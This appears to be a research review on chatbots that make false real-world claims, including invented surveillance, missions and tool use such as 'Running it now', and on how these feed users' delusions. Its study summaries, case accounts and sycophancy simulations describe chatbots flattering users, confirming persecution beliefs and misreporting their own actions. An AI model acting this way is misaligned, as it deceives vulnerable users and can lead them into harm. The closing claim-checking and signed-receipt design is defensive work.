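None of the 28 codes specifically covers claims about surveillance or missions. A rater could code "They have been watching your house" as an endorsed delusion if it seemed implausible enough, as a misrepresented ability if the chatbot claimed to know it from a source it couldn't reach, or as neither. One chatbot told a user that they would be interviewed, "Monitored (a little)", validated, trusted and recruited. The researchers quote this as an example of a chatbot claiming that other people admire the user.

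The short summaries of the logs give a rough idea of how often such themes came up. Three of the 19 users felt somebody was watching them. One had come to believe, through discussions of science fiction, that they were a character with supernatural powers. Another thought the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them. The third believed that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

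In a fourth log, the chatbot persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Two other users felt they had to report discoveries to the authorities, and one of them decided to notify space agencies. In total, six of the 19 logs involve a watcher, a hidden enemy or a report to officials. But the summaries often don't show whether the idea came from the user or the chatbot, so the six can't all be counted as cases where a chatbot invented surveillance or a mission.

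### The same conversations with newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used conversations from 18 of these people to test other models. They cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and used software to pick out windows in which a given behaviour was common. Eight researchers then read these and kept up to 50 for each of 16 chatbot behaviours. For misrepresented abilities, they kept 39 windows from 14 people.

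The tested model writes a new reply to each user message in a window, and the judge model, this time GPT-5.1, scores it. The researchers then discard the new reply, so the next test continues from the original chatbot's reply. A window of 20 messages normally gives ten scored replies, and each model's score for misrepresented abilities comes from about 350 replies.

The table gives the percentage of replies that matched each of two codes. "Original chatbots" means the replies that the users actually received.

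| Model | Misrepresents its abilities (%) | Endorses a delusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26.6 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.7 | 61.9 |
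| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, low reasoning | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| Original chatbots | 86.0 | 85.4 |

GPT-5.4 misrepresented its abilities about a seventh as often as GPT-4o, which suggests that a developer can greatly reduce the behaviour. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the small Qwen model did better than the much larger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the Gavalas lawsuit, misrepresented its abilities in more than half of its replies.

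More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.4, but the drop from 5.1% to 1.4% is only about 13 replies. For all four delusion-related behaviours together, the effect of high reasoning was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In one reply that matched the code, Grok told a user who had mentioned being on page 59 of a novel, "I felt the ache rise the moment your eyes moved across page 59", and described sitting with the user in the lamplight. Read literally, this is a claim that Grok could observe the user reading. Grok also wrote that it was there "in my mind", so a reader might take the passage as romance or as a report. The reply mentions no agency or enemy, and the percentages in the table don't show how many of the matches involved one.

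The GPT-5.4 and Claude models all scored higher for misrepresenting their abilities than for endorsing delusions. A model may therefore avoid endorsing a user's delusion but still overstate what it can do. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two scores come from different windows.

The researchers chose passages in which a chatbot had already behaved badly, so these percentages are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. But the test may underestimate the rates for some products, because it leaves out their memory and system prompts.

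The correction from 36.7% to 13% can't simply be repeated here, because precision depends on how common real cases are, and real cases are far more common in passages that people picked for containing them. The judge model is also different, although GPT-5.1 agreed with human raters about as well as Gemini had across the 16 codes. Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. False alarms can make up at most 5.1% of GPT-5.4's replies, the share that GPT-5.1 flagged, but they could make up much more of Grok's, since it flagged 66.3% of those.

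Other tests use simulated users. Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech published in 2025, has a judge model rate simulated conversations on nine kinds of behaviour. Moore and colleagues report that every model he tested reinforced delusions. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), Weilnhammer and colleagues had models talk to simulated users with particular psychological profiles. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses simulated conversations to test ways of reducing such behaviour. These tests can compare models under the same conditions, but their rates depend on the invented users, so they can't show how often real people receive false claims.

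### A week of ordinary Claude conversations

Only the company that runs a chatbot can easily observe ordinary use, because it holds the conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Clio, a tool that has language models read and summarise conversations so that people can study patterns without reading private chats.

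The study is about disempowerment, which includes handing moral judgments or personal decisions to a chatbot. "Reality distortion potential", the part relevant to real-world claims, is a conversation's potential to leave the user with false beliefs. It has four levels, from none to severe. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusional belief (the study's example is "you're right about the government plot") or gives the user fabricated information.

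A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distortion in the rest. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as the user adopting the false belief or acting on it.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and actual distortion in 0.048% (about one in 2,100). The second group can include conversations with only moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the first. The researchers consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, since someone may act on a false belief and never return to mention it.

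The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential if Claude's rate applied to it. Its rate could differ, because the rate depends heavily on what people talk about. Moderate or severe potential for any of the study's kinds of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's conversations. A companion chatbot could therefore have a much higher rate even if it ran on the same model.

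Anthropic's model was judging Anthropic's product, so the quality of the check against human ratings matters. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. Agreement within one level is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "moderate" would meet it for every human rating except "none". The first filter also missed a little over a tenth of the conversations that should have received the full rating.

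### Validation and invention

Sharma and colleagues also examined how the distortion came about in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. The most common way was sycophantic validation, in which Claude endorsed what the user already believed, followed by false precision, meaning exact or confident answers about things nobody could know. Claude rarely fabricated information outright.

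This seems to conflict with the cases of Gavalas and Brooks, whose chatbots invented robots, door codes and complaints procedures. Those cases are extreme, involve other companies' products, and may be unusual. The method could also have missed some inventions. Software grouped descriptions of similar conversations into clusters, and Opus 4.5 classified a summary of each cluster. If a chatbot spent 40 replies mostly agreeing with a user and invented a database search in one of them, the summary might mention only the agreement.

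A chatbot can also make a surveillance claim just by agreeing with the user. In one cluster of severe cases, users talked with Claude about surveillance and persecution, often for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. They brought suspicions about events such as technical glitches and coincidences, and some asked "am I crazy?" Claude had no way of knowing whether the suspicions were true, but it answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain", and treated the events as proof of plots that could involve relatives, colleagues or intelligence services.

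Another cluster contained about 50 cases in which users had adopted false beliefs and often seemed to have acted on them. The beliefs included coordinated surveillance by police or intelligence agencies, dead people being alive and stalking the user, and vast financial frauds. Users sent confrontational messages, ended relationships and prepared public announcements. Most users still held the belief at the end of the conversation. The summary groups these beliefs together, so it doesn't show how many cases involved surveillance.

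The problem may have grown. Among conversations that users left feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have begun leaving feedback. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relies on ratings to find bad replies could miss them.

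### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 560,000 people.

The estimate concerns what users write. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the crisis or replied well. A user's delusion may have begun years earlier, and ChatGPT may have answered carefully.

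Such rare events are also hard to count. In an invented example, 70 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and the software correctly flags 63 of them. It also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, or about 100 people. The company would report 163 users in crisis, more than twice the true number, even though its software was right about 99.9% of the users who were not in crisis. If the software wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the total would be 73, close to the true number.

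Moore and colleagues recommend caution about any proportion that comes from a judge model, and ask companies to check such figures by hand and publish their methods. Their own label for misrepresented abilities is a good reason to do so.

### Why the figures can't be combined

The published rates count different things and use different denominators. The first row repeats a result from Tang and colleagues, who gave small models requests such as setting a reminder.

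| Work | Percentage of what | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Replies by four small models without tools to requests for a later action | A claim to have done something the model hadn't done | 8.7% |
| Moore and colleagues, chat logs | Chatbot messages to 19 people who reported harm | Misrepresented abilities | 36.7% flagged, about 13% after correction |
| Moore and colleagues, *DelusionEval* | New replies in selected harmful passages | Misrepresented abilities | 1.4% to 66.3%, depending on the model |
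| Sharma and colleagues | One week of Claude conversations | Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | 0.07% |

The last two rates are almost identical by coincidence. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations, based on what Claude's replies might lead a user to believe, while OpenAI's is a share of people, based on the state they seem to be in.

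The study doesn't include the information needed to convert a rate per conversation into a rate per user. Suppose everyone had ten conversations a week and 0.076% of all conversations were severe. The share of users affected that week could be anywhere from 0.076%, if every conversation those users had was severe, to 0.76%, if no user had more than one severe conversation.

It would also be wrong to multiply OpenAI's 0.07% by the 13% from the chat logs to estimate how many people receive false claims. The researchers behind the 13% selected people who had experienced delusions with a chatbot, and many of the users in OpenAI's estimate may not have. The calculation would leave out people who show no sign of psychosis or mania, such as a tenant who believes a chatbot's false claim that it emailed her landlord.

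None of these rates isolates invented surveillance or missions. Moore's team has published its labelling tool, so researchers with access to chat logs could add a label for each. Missions would probably be easier to label, because a message that sends the user somewhere at a set time is usually recognisable from the text. Invented surveillance is harder, because a judge model that reads only the chat can't check whether anyone is really watching the user.

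## Why people believe the claims and act on them

Users often cannot check a surveillance claim any better than a judge model can. The woman with the van could check a claim that it was raining by looking out of the window, but she has no access to a vehicle register. When the chatbot writes "I ran the plate", she can only decide how far to trust it.

### From a sentence to an errand

True details can make a claim seem verified when it hasn't been. A chatbot might tell a user that she is being watched, and mention a van on her street and a car park behind the library. She can check that both exist, and finding that the chatbot was right about them can feel like confirmation of the surveillance. But both would be there even if nobody had ever watched her, so neither is evidence that anyone has. The storage site that Jonathan Gavalas drove to was also real.

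A reason for secrecy then keeps the user from checking the story with other people. If the chatbot writes that her sister may be talking to the contractor, she probably won't ask her sister, who might have said the story made no sense. Gemini allegedly made a similar claim about Gavalas's father.

"Be at the car park at nine" leaves her only a few hours to ask anyone else. She doesn't have to be convinced to go, either. Suppose the trip costs her an amount of trouble c and, if the story is true, spares her a harm that she rates at b. Going seems worthwhile if her belief p in the story satisfies

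p × b > c, or p > c / b

If a harm seems 50 times as bad as the trip to prevent it, the trip will seem worthwhile to someone who thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the danger is real. A chatbot can therefore make a trip seem worthwhile by making the danger sound worse, even if the danger becomes no more believable.

When the task fails, the user may ask the chatbot why. Micky Small, whom ChatGPT had sent to meet a soulmate, was at a beach when she asked whether it was sure the woman would be there. "She's real. She's coming," it replied, according to CBS News. When no truck arrived, Gavalas also questioned the chatbot that had promised it, and its reply likewise continued the story.

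This sequence comes from a handful of cases that ended badly enough for someone to sue or talk to a reporter. They show how a claim can lead a person to act, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the people who read a message like the one about the car park and didn't act on it.

### How much a confirmation is worth

Suppose the woman starts with a 1% belief that somebody is watching her, which is odds of 1 to 99. She thinks the chatbot would confirm a true suspicion 90% of the time and a false one only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each confirmation then multiplies her odds by

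0.9 / 0.1 = 9

She asks three times, and the chatbot confirms her suspicion each time. If she treats the answers as independent, her odds become 9³ = 729 to 99, so she is about 88% confident that her suspicion is true.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about how often the chatbot confirms false suspicions. If it confirms 80% of them, each confirmation should multiply her odds by only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Three confirmations should raise her odds to about 1.42 to 99, a belief of 1.4%, but she has become almost certain.

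The answers aren't independent, either, because the chatbot writes each one with its earlier replies in context. If the later replies only repeat the first, all three count as one confirmation. Her belief should then be 9 / (9 + 99), or about 8%, even if the chatbot is as reliable as she imagines.

A user may come to trust a chatbot through ordinary use. Someone who has had good answers about recipes and tax forms has some reason to expect a good answer about a van parked outside, but the chatbot can draw on plenty of text about tax forms and none about who is in the van. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a psychiatric case report, cites experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. It also cites research in which people's trust depended on how intelligent they thought a model was, not on how human it seemed. A user who knows she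 is talking to a machine may therefore still trust it too much.

### Why watchers are hard to disprove

A skilled watcher is hard to see, so an empty street is weak evidence that nobody is there. Suppose the woman would spot a real watcher on one evening in ten and would see nobody if there were no watcher. Each empty evening multiplies the odds she gives to being watched by 0.9. She would need 19 empty evenings in a row to lower her belief from 88% to about 50%. One more confirmation from the chatbot, taken at face value, would cancel about 21 such evenings.

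Other people's word could help much more, unless she suspects them. Say that her sister would always deny the surveillance if it were imaginary, and would deny it only 20% of the time if it were real. The sister's denial then multiplies the odds by 0.2. Now suppose the chatbot persuades the woman that, if the surveillance is real, there is a 70% chance that her sister is helping the watchers. A helper would always deny it, so the chance of a denial if the surveillance is real rises to

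0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

The same denial, in the same words, now has much less effect.

| What happens when her belief is 88% | New belief |
|---|---|
| She sees nobody outside for one evening | 87% |
| Her sister, whom she trusts, says nobody is watching | 60% |
| Her sister says so after the chatbot has cast suspicion on her | 85% |
| The chatbot confirms the surveillance again | 98.5% |

Police might deny a real investigation to protect it, so their denial can't settle the matter for someone who already suspects them. If a relative suggests that this person see a doctor, the suggestion can look like part of a plan to discredit him or her.

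Anyone could reason this way, but some people resist contrary evidence more than these calculations would justify. A case review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, lists people with this bias among those vulnerable to harm from chatbots, along with socially isolated people, who have fewer relatives or friends to contradict the chatbot.

Reports of harm contain many such beliefs. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that users and people close to them had sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians judged delusions to be clearly present in 102 of them. Of these, 35 involved persecution and 58 involved grandiosity, an inflated belief in one's own importance or powers. Morrin and colleagues suggest that grandiosity might have been more common because chatbots tend to flatter.

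Grandiose and persecutory beliefs can also reinforce each other. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he had broken the world's encryption and that an agency was watching him. Someone who believes the first claim has a reason to expect to be watched, and signs of surveillance would suggest that the discovery is real.

### When the user reasons perfectly

The woman with the van mistook a chatbot's flattery for honest information. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined whether a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly could also become convinced of something false. They built a mathematical model of a conversation and simulated it on a computer, without real people or chatbots.

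In the model, the user is unsure which of two statements is true and starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two statements. The chance that she picks a statement equals her current belief in it.
2. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each favours the true statement with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot makes a claim about one of the two pieces.
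4. The user updates her belief.

In a share π of rounds, the bot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the user's last statement, even if it has to invent the evidence. In the other rounds, it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.

A user who doesn't suspect flattery multiplies her odds that a statement is true by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 for each claim in its favour, and divides them by 1.5 for each claim against it. She passes 99% confidence in the false statement once she has heard 12 more claims for it than against it, because 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

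The danger is that each round affects the next. A single claim supporting the false statement raises the user's belief in it from 50% to 60%, so she is more likely to say it again, and a sycophantic bot will then support it again. The bot has no goal of convincing her of anything. In the simulations, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood, depending partly on what they happened to say early on.

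When the bot never flattered, users very rarely became convinced of the false statement. The settings imply a rate below (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. When the bot always flattered, half of the users became convinced. Even when it flattered only 10% of the time, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial bot. The researchers cite a measurement of 50% to 70% as an estimate of how often real models flatter.

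To test whether bad information alone could explain these spirals, the researchers also simulated a bot that invented claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users too, but fewer than the flattering bot did at every level of π above zero. Flattery therefore added to the harm caused by the invented claims alone.

They then tried a flatterer that could only tell the truth. It caused fewer spirals but still more than the impartial bot. An impartial bot mentions evidence for the falsehood in 40% of rounds. When a user has just voiced the falsehood, a truthful flatterer can support it whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens in

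1 − (3/5)² = 64%

of cases. A chatbot could do something similar to the woman with the van if it told her only true stories about contractors that spy on people.

### Why a warning doesn't fully protect her

The next simulated user knows how the bot works and that it may flatter her, but not how often it does. She estimates the rate as they talk. If the bot agrees with her even when she changes her mind, she can conclude that its agreement is weak evidence that she is right.

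Knowing this made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. When the bot agrees with her, it may be flattering her or she may be right, and a bot that flatters moderately often is still honest often enough to make the second explanation plausible. From π = 0.6 upwards, the rate of spirals fell because the flattery became so constant that she could spot it.

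A chatbot that flattered the informed user with selected facts was harder to spot and caused more spirals than one that invented evidence, probably because selected facts look more like an honest sample. Requiring chatbots to cite real sources would therefore not be enough if they choose those sources to please the user.

Chandra and colleagues compare this result to a classic one from economics, in which a prosecutor's strategy works even on a judge who knows what it is. In the standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts all of that 60% even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

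An ideal reasoner can go wrong only so often, though. By a general property of Bayesian updating, if she starts out 50% sure of the falsehood, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it can't exceed 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery she considered possible. For a user who knows about flattery, the finding that "even ideal Bayesians" can be misled is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The researchers reply in effect that small rates matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who remarked that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

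The starting belief of 50% also makes spirals easier. A trusting user who started at 1% would need 23 more claims for the falsehood than against it, instead of 12. The researchers chose their numbers arbitrarily, and they report that changing them alters the rates but not the overall pattern. A more serious omission is that the simulated user gets all her information from the bot, and none from other people or her own observations.

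In the model, a user can fall into a delusional spiral without reasoning carelessly, but real users may not reason as the model assumes. Brooks and Eugene Torres both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them and carried on. This fits the simulations, but their reasons may have been quite different. In experiments that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

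### How people got in and out

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with nine people about their own episodes. The Stanford-led team recruited them from an online community for people who had been through such spirals, so all nine had come to see their episodes that way. People who still believed their chatbot would be unlikely to join such a community.

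Participants often started with practical tasks. One used the chatbot "as a resource tool" before the conversations turned into emotional venting. Others moved on to role-play or long collaborations on subjects such as quantum physics, cryptography and conspiracy theories. The chatbots strongly praised this work, and some participants came to treat them as intellectual authorities. This resembles the trust calculation above, in which people who get useful answers to ordinary questions give more weight to answers nobody can check.

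Some participants then acted outside the chat by publicising work they had done with the chatbot, contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. These acts are closer to Brooks's emails than to Gavalas's missions, and a person might sensibly do the same with a real discovery. Participants also lost sleep and money and strained their relationships. The team's conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, adds that they rejected the concerns of people around them, including family.

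The poster quotes participants' verdicts on what it calls "the break", such as "I was just wrong", but doesn't describe the events that led to them. Individual cases provide some of this detail. Brooks stopped believing his chatbot's claims with the help of a second chatbot. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, has said that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). A fresh chatbot doesn't have that difficulty unless the user gives it the whole history.

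Failed predictions are less reliable at ending the story. Small and Gavalas each set out again after the first prediction failed. A failure can end the story only if the user accepts the plain explanation before the chatbot offers another.

Another person can step in when the user no longer doubts the story. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked felt the same way about her, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Unlike another chatbot, her parents could read its messages and take her to hospital.

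People who stop believing the claims don't always stop using the chatbot. Yang and colleagues interviewed one person who refused to stop because chatbots made them "too productive", and another who had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Recovery may also take a long time. Of the 185 reports in the study by Morrin and colleagues, only eight described a recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms, though most mentioned neither.

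### Did the chatbot cause the illness?

In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that enemies were using an "influencing machine" to put thoughts into their heads and control their bodies from a distance. His account is good evidence that people can develop delusions about machines without software. But unlike the machine his patients imagined, a chatbot is real and replies to its user.

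Pierre and colleagues report a case in which the chatbot's replies were preserved. The patient, Ms A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She had worked with language models and understood them, but had never used a chatbot. After what she called a 36-hour sleep deficit, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing it for information and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

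ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also listed online traces of his life and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, where she recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication.

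The psychiatrists concluded from the chat logs that ChatGPT had helped her delusions form, rather than merely featuring in them as a television or radio might. But she also had a mood disorder, a stimulant prescription and a tendency to magical thinking, and was sleeping very little. Her delusions returned three months later, after her doctor had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and she had again lost sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" and which did little to encourage the delusions.

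Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this relapse supports the view that the chatbot was more a coincidence than a cause. The relapse is weaker evidence about the first episode, because someone who has had one episode may be more likely to have another, whatever set off the first. A case report with chat logs can show the order of events and what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened if Ms A had gone to bed.

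Other cases also have possible causes besides the chatbot. Aquilina's patient had a fever and had not slept for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes a man's psychosis to a drug. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it could have done harm even though it didn't start the illness.

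The effects of lost sleep are especially hard to separate from those of the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on testing chatbots' safety, describes lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people as harms that may come before a crisis. A person may stay up all night because mania has begun or because the conversation is exciting, and the lost sleep can then make psychosis more likely. The lost sleep would be part of the chatbot's effect if the conversation kept the person awake, but a rival explanation if mania did.

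### What medical records can show

Larger studies are less skewed by one unusual patient, but they include much less detail. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

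The Danish study shows that clinicians were recording such harm in ordinary care, so it isn't limited to cases reported in the press. Staff didn't ask every patient about chatbots, so the figure of 38 doesn't show how common the harm is. Østergaard calls it "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of the increase over time to greater staff awareness. He also acknowledges that the study documents no direct causal link. All the patients were receiving psychiatric care, so the study can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

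In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

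People who have a first episode of psychosis may already have had mental health problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six more, the chatbot had become the subject of a delusion.

The link with first episodes has at least two possible explanations. Bergson and colleagues propose that people may be especially open to a chatbot's suggestions while psychosis is developing. Alternatively, doctors who meet a patient for the first time may ask more about what happened just before the illness, and so record more chatbot use. Researchers can't use records to distinguish between these explanations unless staff ask every patient the same questions.

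The timing of the cases suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but does not show that it did. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout. In the reports to the Human Line Project, the onset of harm clustered between April and September 2025, around the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The group began collecting those reports in August 2025, so recent cases may have been easier to find.

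Those reports are also unverified, and the people who sent them already blamed a chatbot. In 50 of the 102 reports with clear delusions, clinicians recorded that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. It may also have done so in cases where the report doesn't mention it. The study has ties to both sides of the dispute, since the chief executive of the Human Line Project is a co-author and two of the psychiatrists have OpenAI funding for other research.

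Some clinicians have also linked chatbot use to delusions. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people facing violent felony charges whom she evaluated in one year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. In a survey of psychologists, 15% reported patients with delusional thinking associated with AI use, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Like the earlier evidence, these figures don't show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

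### Illness, chatbot or both

Psychiatrists can attribute a psychosis to both prior illness and the chatbot. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use the stress-vulnerability model, in which a psychosis develops when stress acts on an existing predisposition. The chatbot would be one such stress. Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, also points to both personal vulnerability and amplification by the technology. One of his examples is a 56-year-old man in Connecticut with a history of harmful drinking and a suicide attempt. ChatGPT told him that he was right to feel watched.

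This is the most plausible reading of the cases so far, but nobody has established it. A 2026 literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The model also fits almost any outcome, because a user's degree of vulnerability can be used afterward to explain either why he fell ill or why he didn't.

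The disagreement affects whether users or AI companies should change. Pierre and colleagues recommend more sleep, breaks from chatbots and better public understanding of AI, as well as regulation and safer products. In a published reply, *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, Columbia University psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla objects to the emphasis on users. Ms A's case partly supports his objection, because she knew how language models work and still became ill.

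A chatbot may also be responsible for what a person does without having caused their illness. Even if Gavalas would have become psychotic and believed he was being watched anyway, that would not explain why he drove to the storage site in Doral. Hospital records may help to show whether chatbots make people ill, but only the transcripts can show who sent Gavalas to the site.

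## How false real-world claims can be detected

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote, but usually not whether it was true. Checking a claim requires a second record, such as the tool log, and a way to match it to the transcript.

### A checking procedure

A program could run the following steps on every reply before the user sees it, and a person could run them later on a saved transcript.

1. Split the reply into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
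2. Decide whether the chatbot offers the claim as fact or as part of a story that both sides plainly treat as fiction. If that is unclear, treat it as fact.
3. Label the claim as an action, access or surveillance claim. A mission is an instruction, so check the story behind it.
4. Name the tool or source that the claim would need.
5. Look for that tool or source in the tool log and the context.
6. Mark the claim as supported if the record agrees with it, contradicted if the record conflicts with it, and unsupported if there is no record either way.
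7. Choose a response, such as showing the reply, changing it or passing it to a person.

Gemini allegedly told Jonathan Gavalas, "Plate received. Running it now." That reply contains two claims, and the follow-up about the black Ford Expedition adds two more. Gavalas had asked weeks earlier whether they were role-playing, and Gemini allegedly said no, so all four count as factual claims at step 2. The press accounts include no tool log, so the marks below depend on Google's records.

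| Claim | What it would need | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Plate received" | A photo with a legible plate | Supported if the photo is in the context |
| "Running it now" | A tool connected to a vehicle register | Contradicted if a complete log shows no such call |
| The plate belongs to a black Ford Expedition | A result from the register | Unsupported without one, even if the photo shows a black Ford |
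| The car is "from the Miami operation" | A source that describes the operation and the car | Unsupported unless the chatbot had such a source |

Splitting the reply matters because "plate received" was probably true. A checker that gave the whole reply one mark might accept all of it because half was accurate.

### A claim that no log can settle

Tool logs don't record whether someone is watching a user's house, so if a chatbot says "They are watching your house," the checker can only look for a source. It might find a news article, a letter the user uploaded, or only the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's replies. Those messages show only that the user is worried, and the chatbot's replies can't be evidence for their own claims. Without another source, the claim is unsupported.

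A claim with no identifiable source can still be true. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that labels each claim by its basis. The basis may be a tool's output, an inference or comparison drawn from that output, an outside source, or a search that found nothing. NabaOS labels a claim with none of these "ungrounded". In Basu's test, 71.2% of ungrounded claims were correct, because models can state many facts correctly without looking them up. They can't determine who is in a particular van without looking, but the lack of a source is not evidence that the van is empty. A checker can report that the chatbot had no source for its claim of surveillance, but it should not add that nobody is watching.

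Reassuring claims need the same check. If a chatbot writes "I searched the federal database and found nothing about you", the log should contain a search of that database and an empty result.

### Comparing claims with the log

Each time a tool call runs, NabaOS writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a short digital fingerprint of the inputs and of the output. It then signs the receipt:

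signature = HMAC(secret key, receipt ID | tool name | input fingerprint | output fingerprint | time)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and some text into a code. The model never receives the key, so it can't produce a valid code for a call that didn't happen. If the chatbot cites a search and no receipt exists, the claim fails the check. An ordinary log would also catch false claims from a model that merely guesses, as long as the model can't write to the log. The codes matter more when an agent can access the computer that stores the log.

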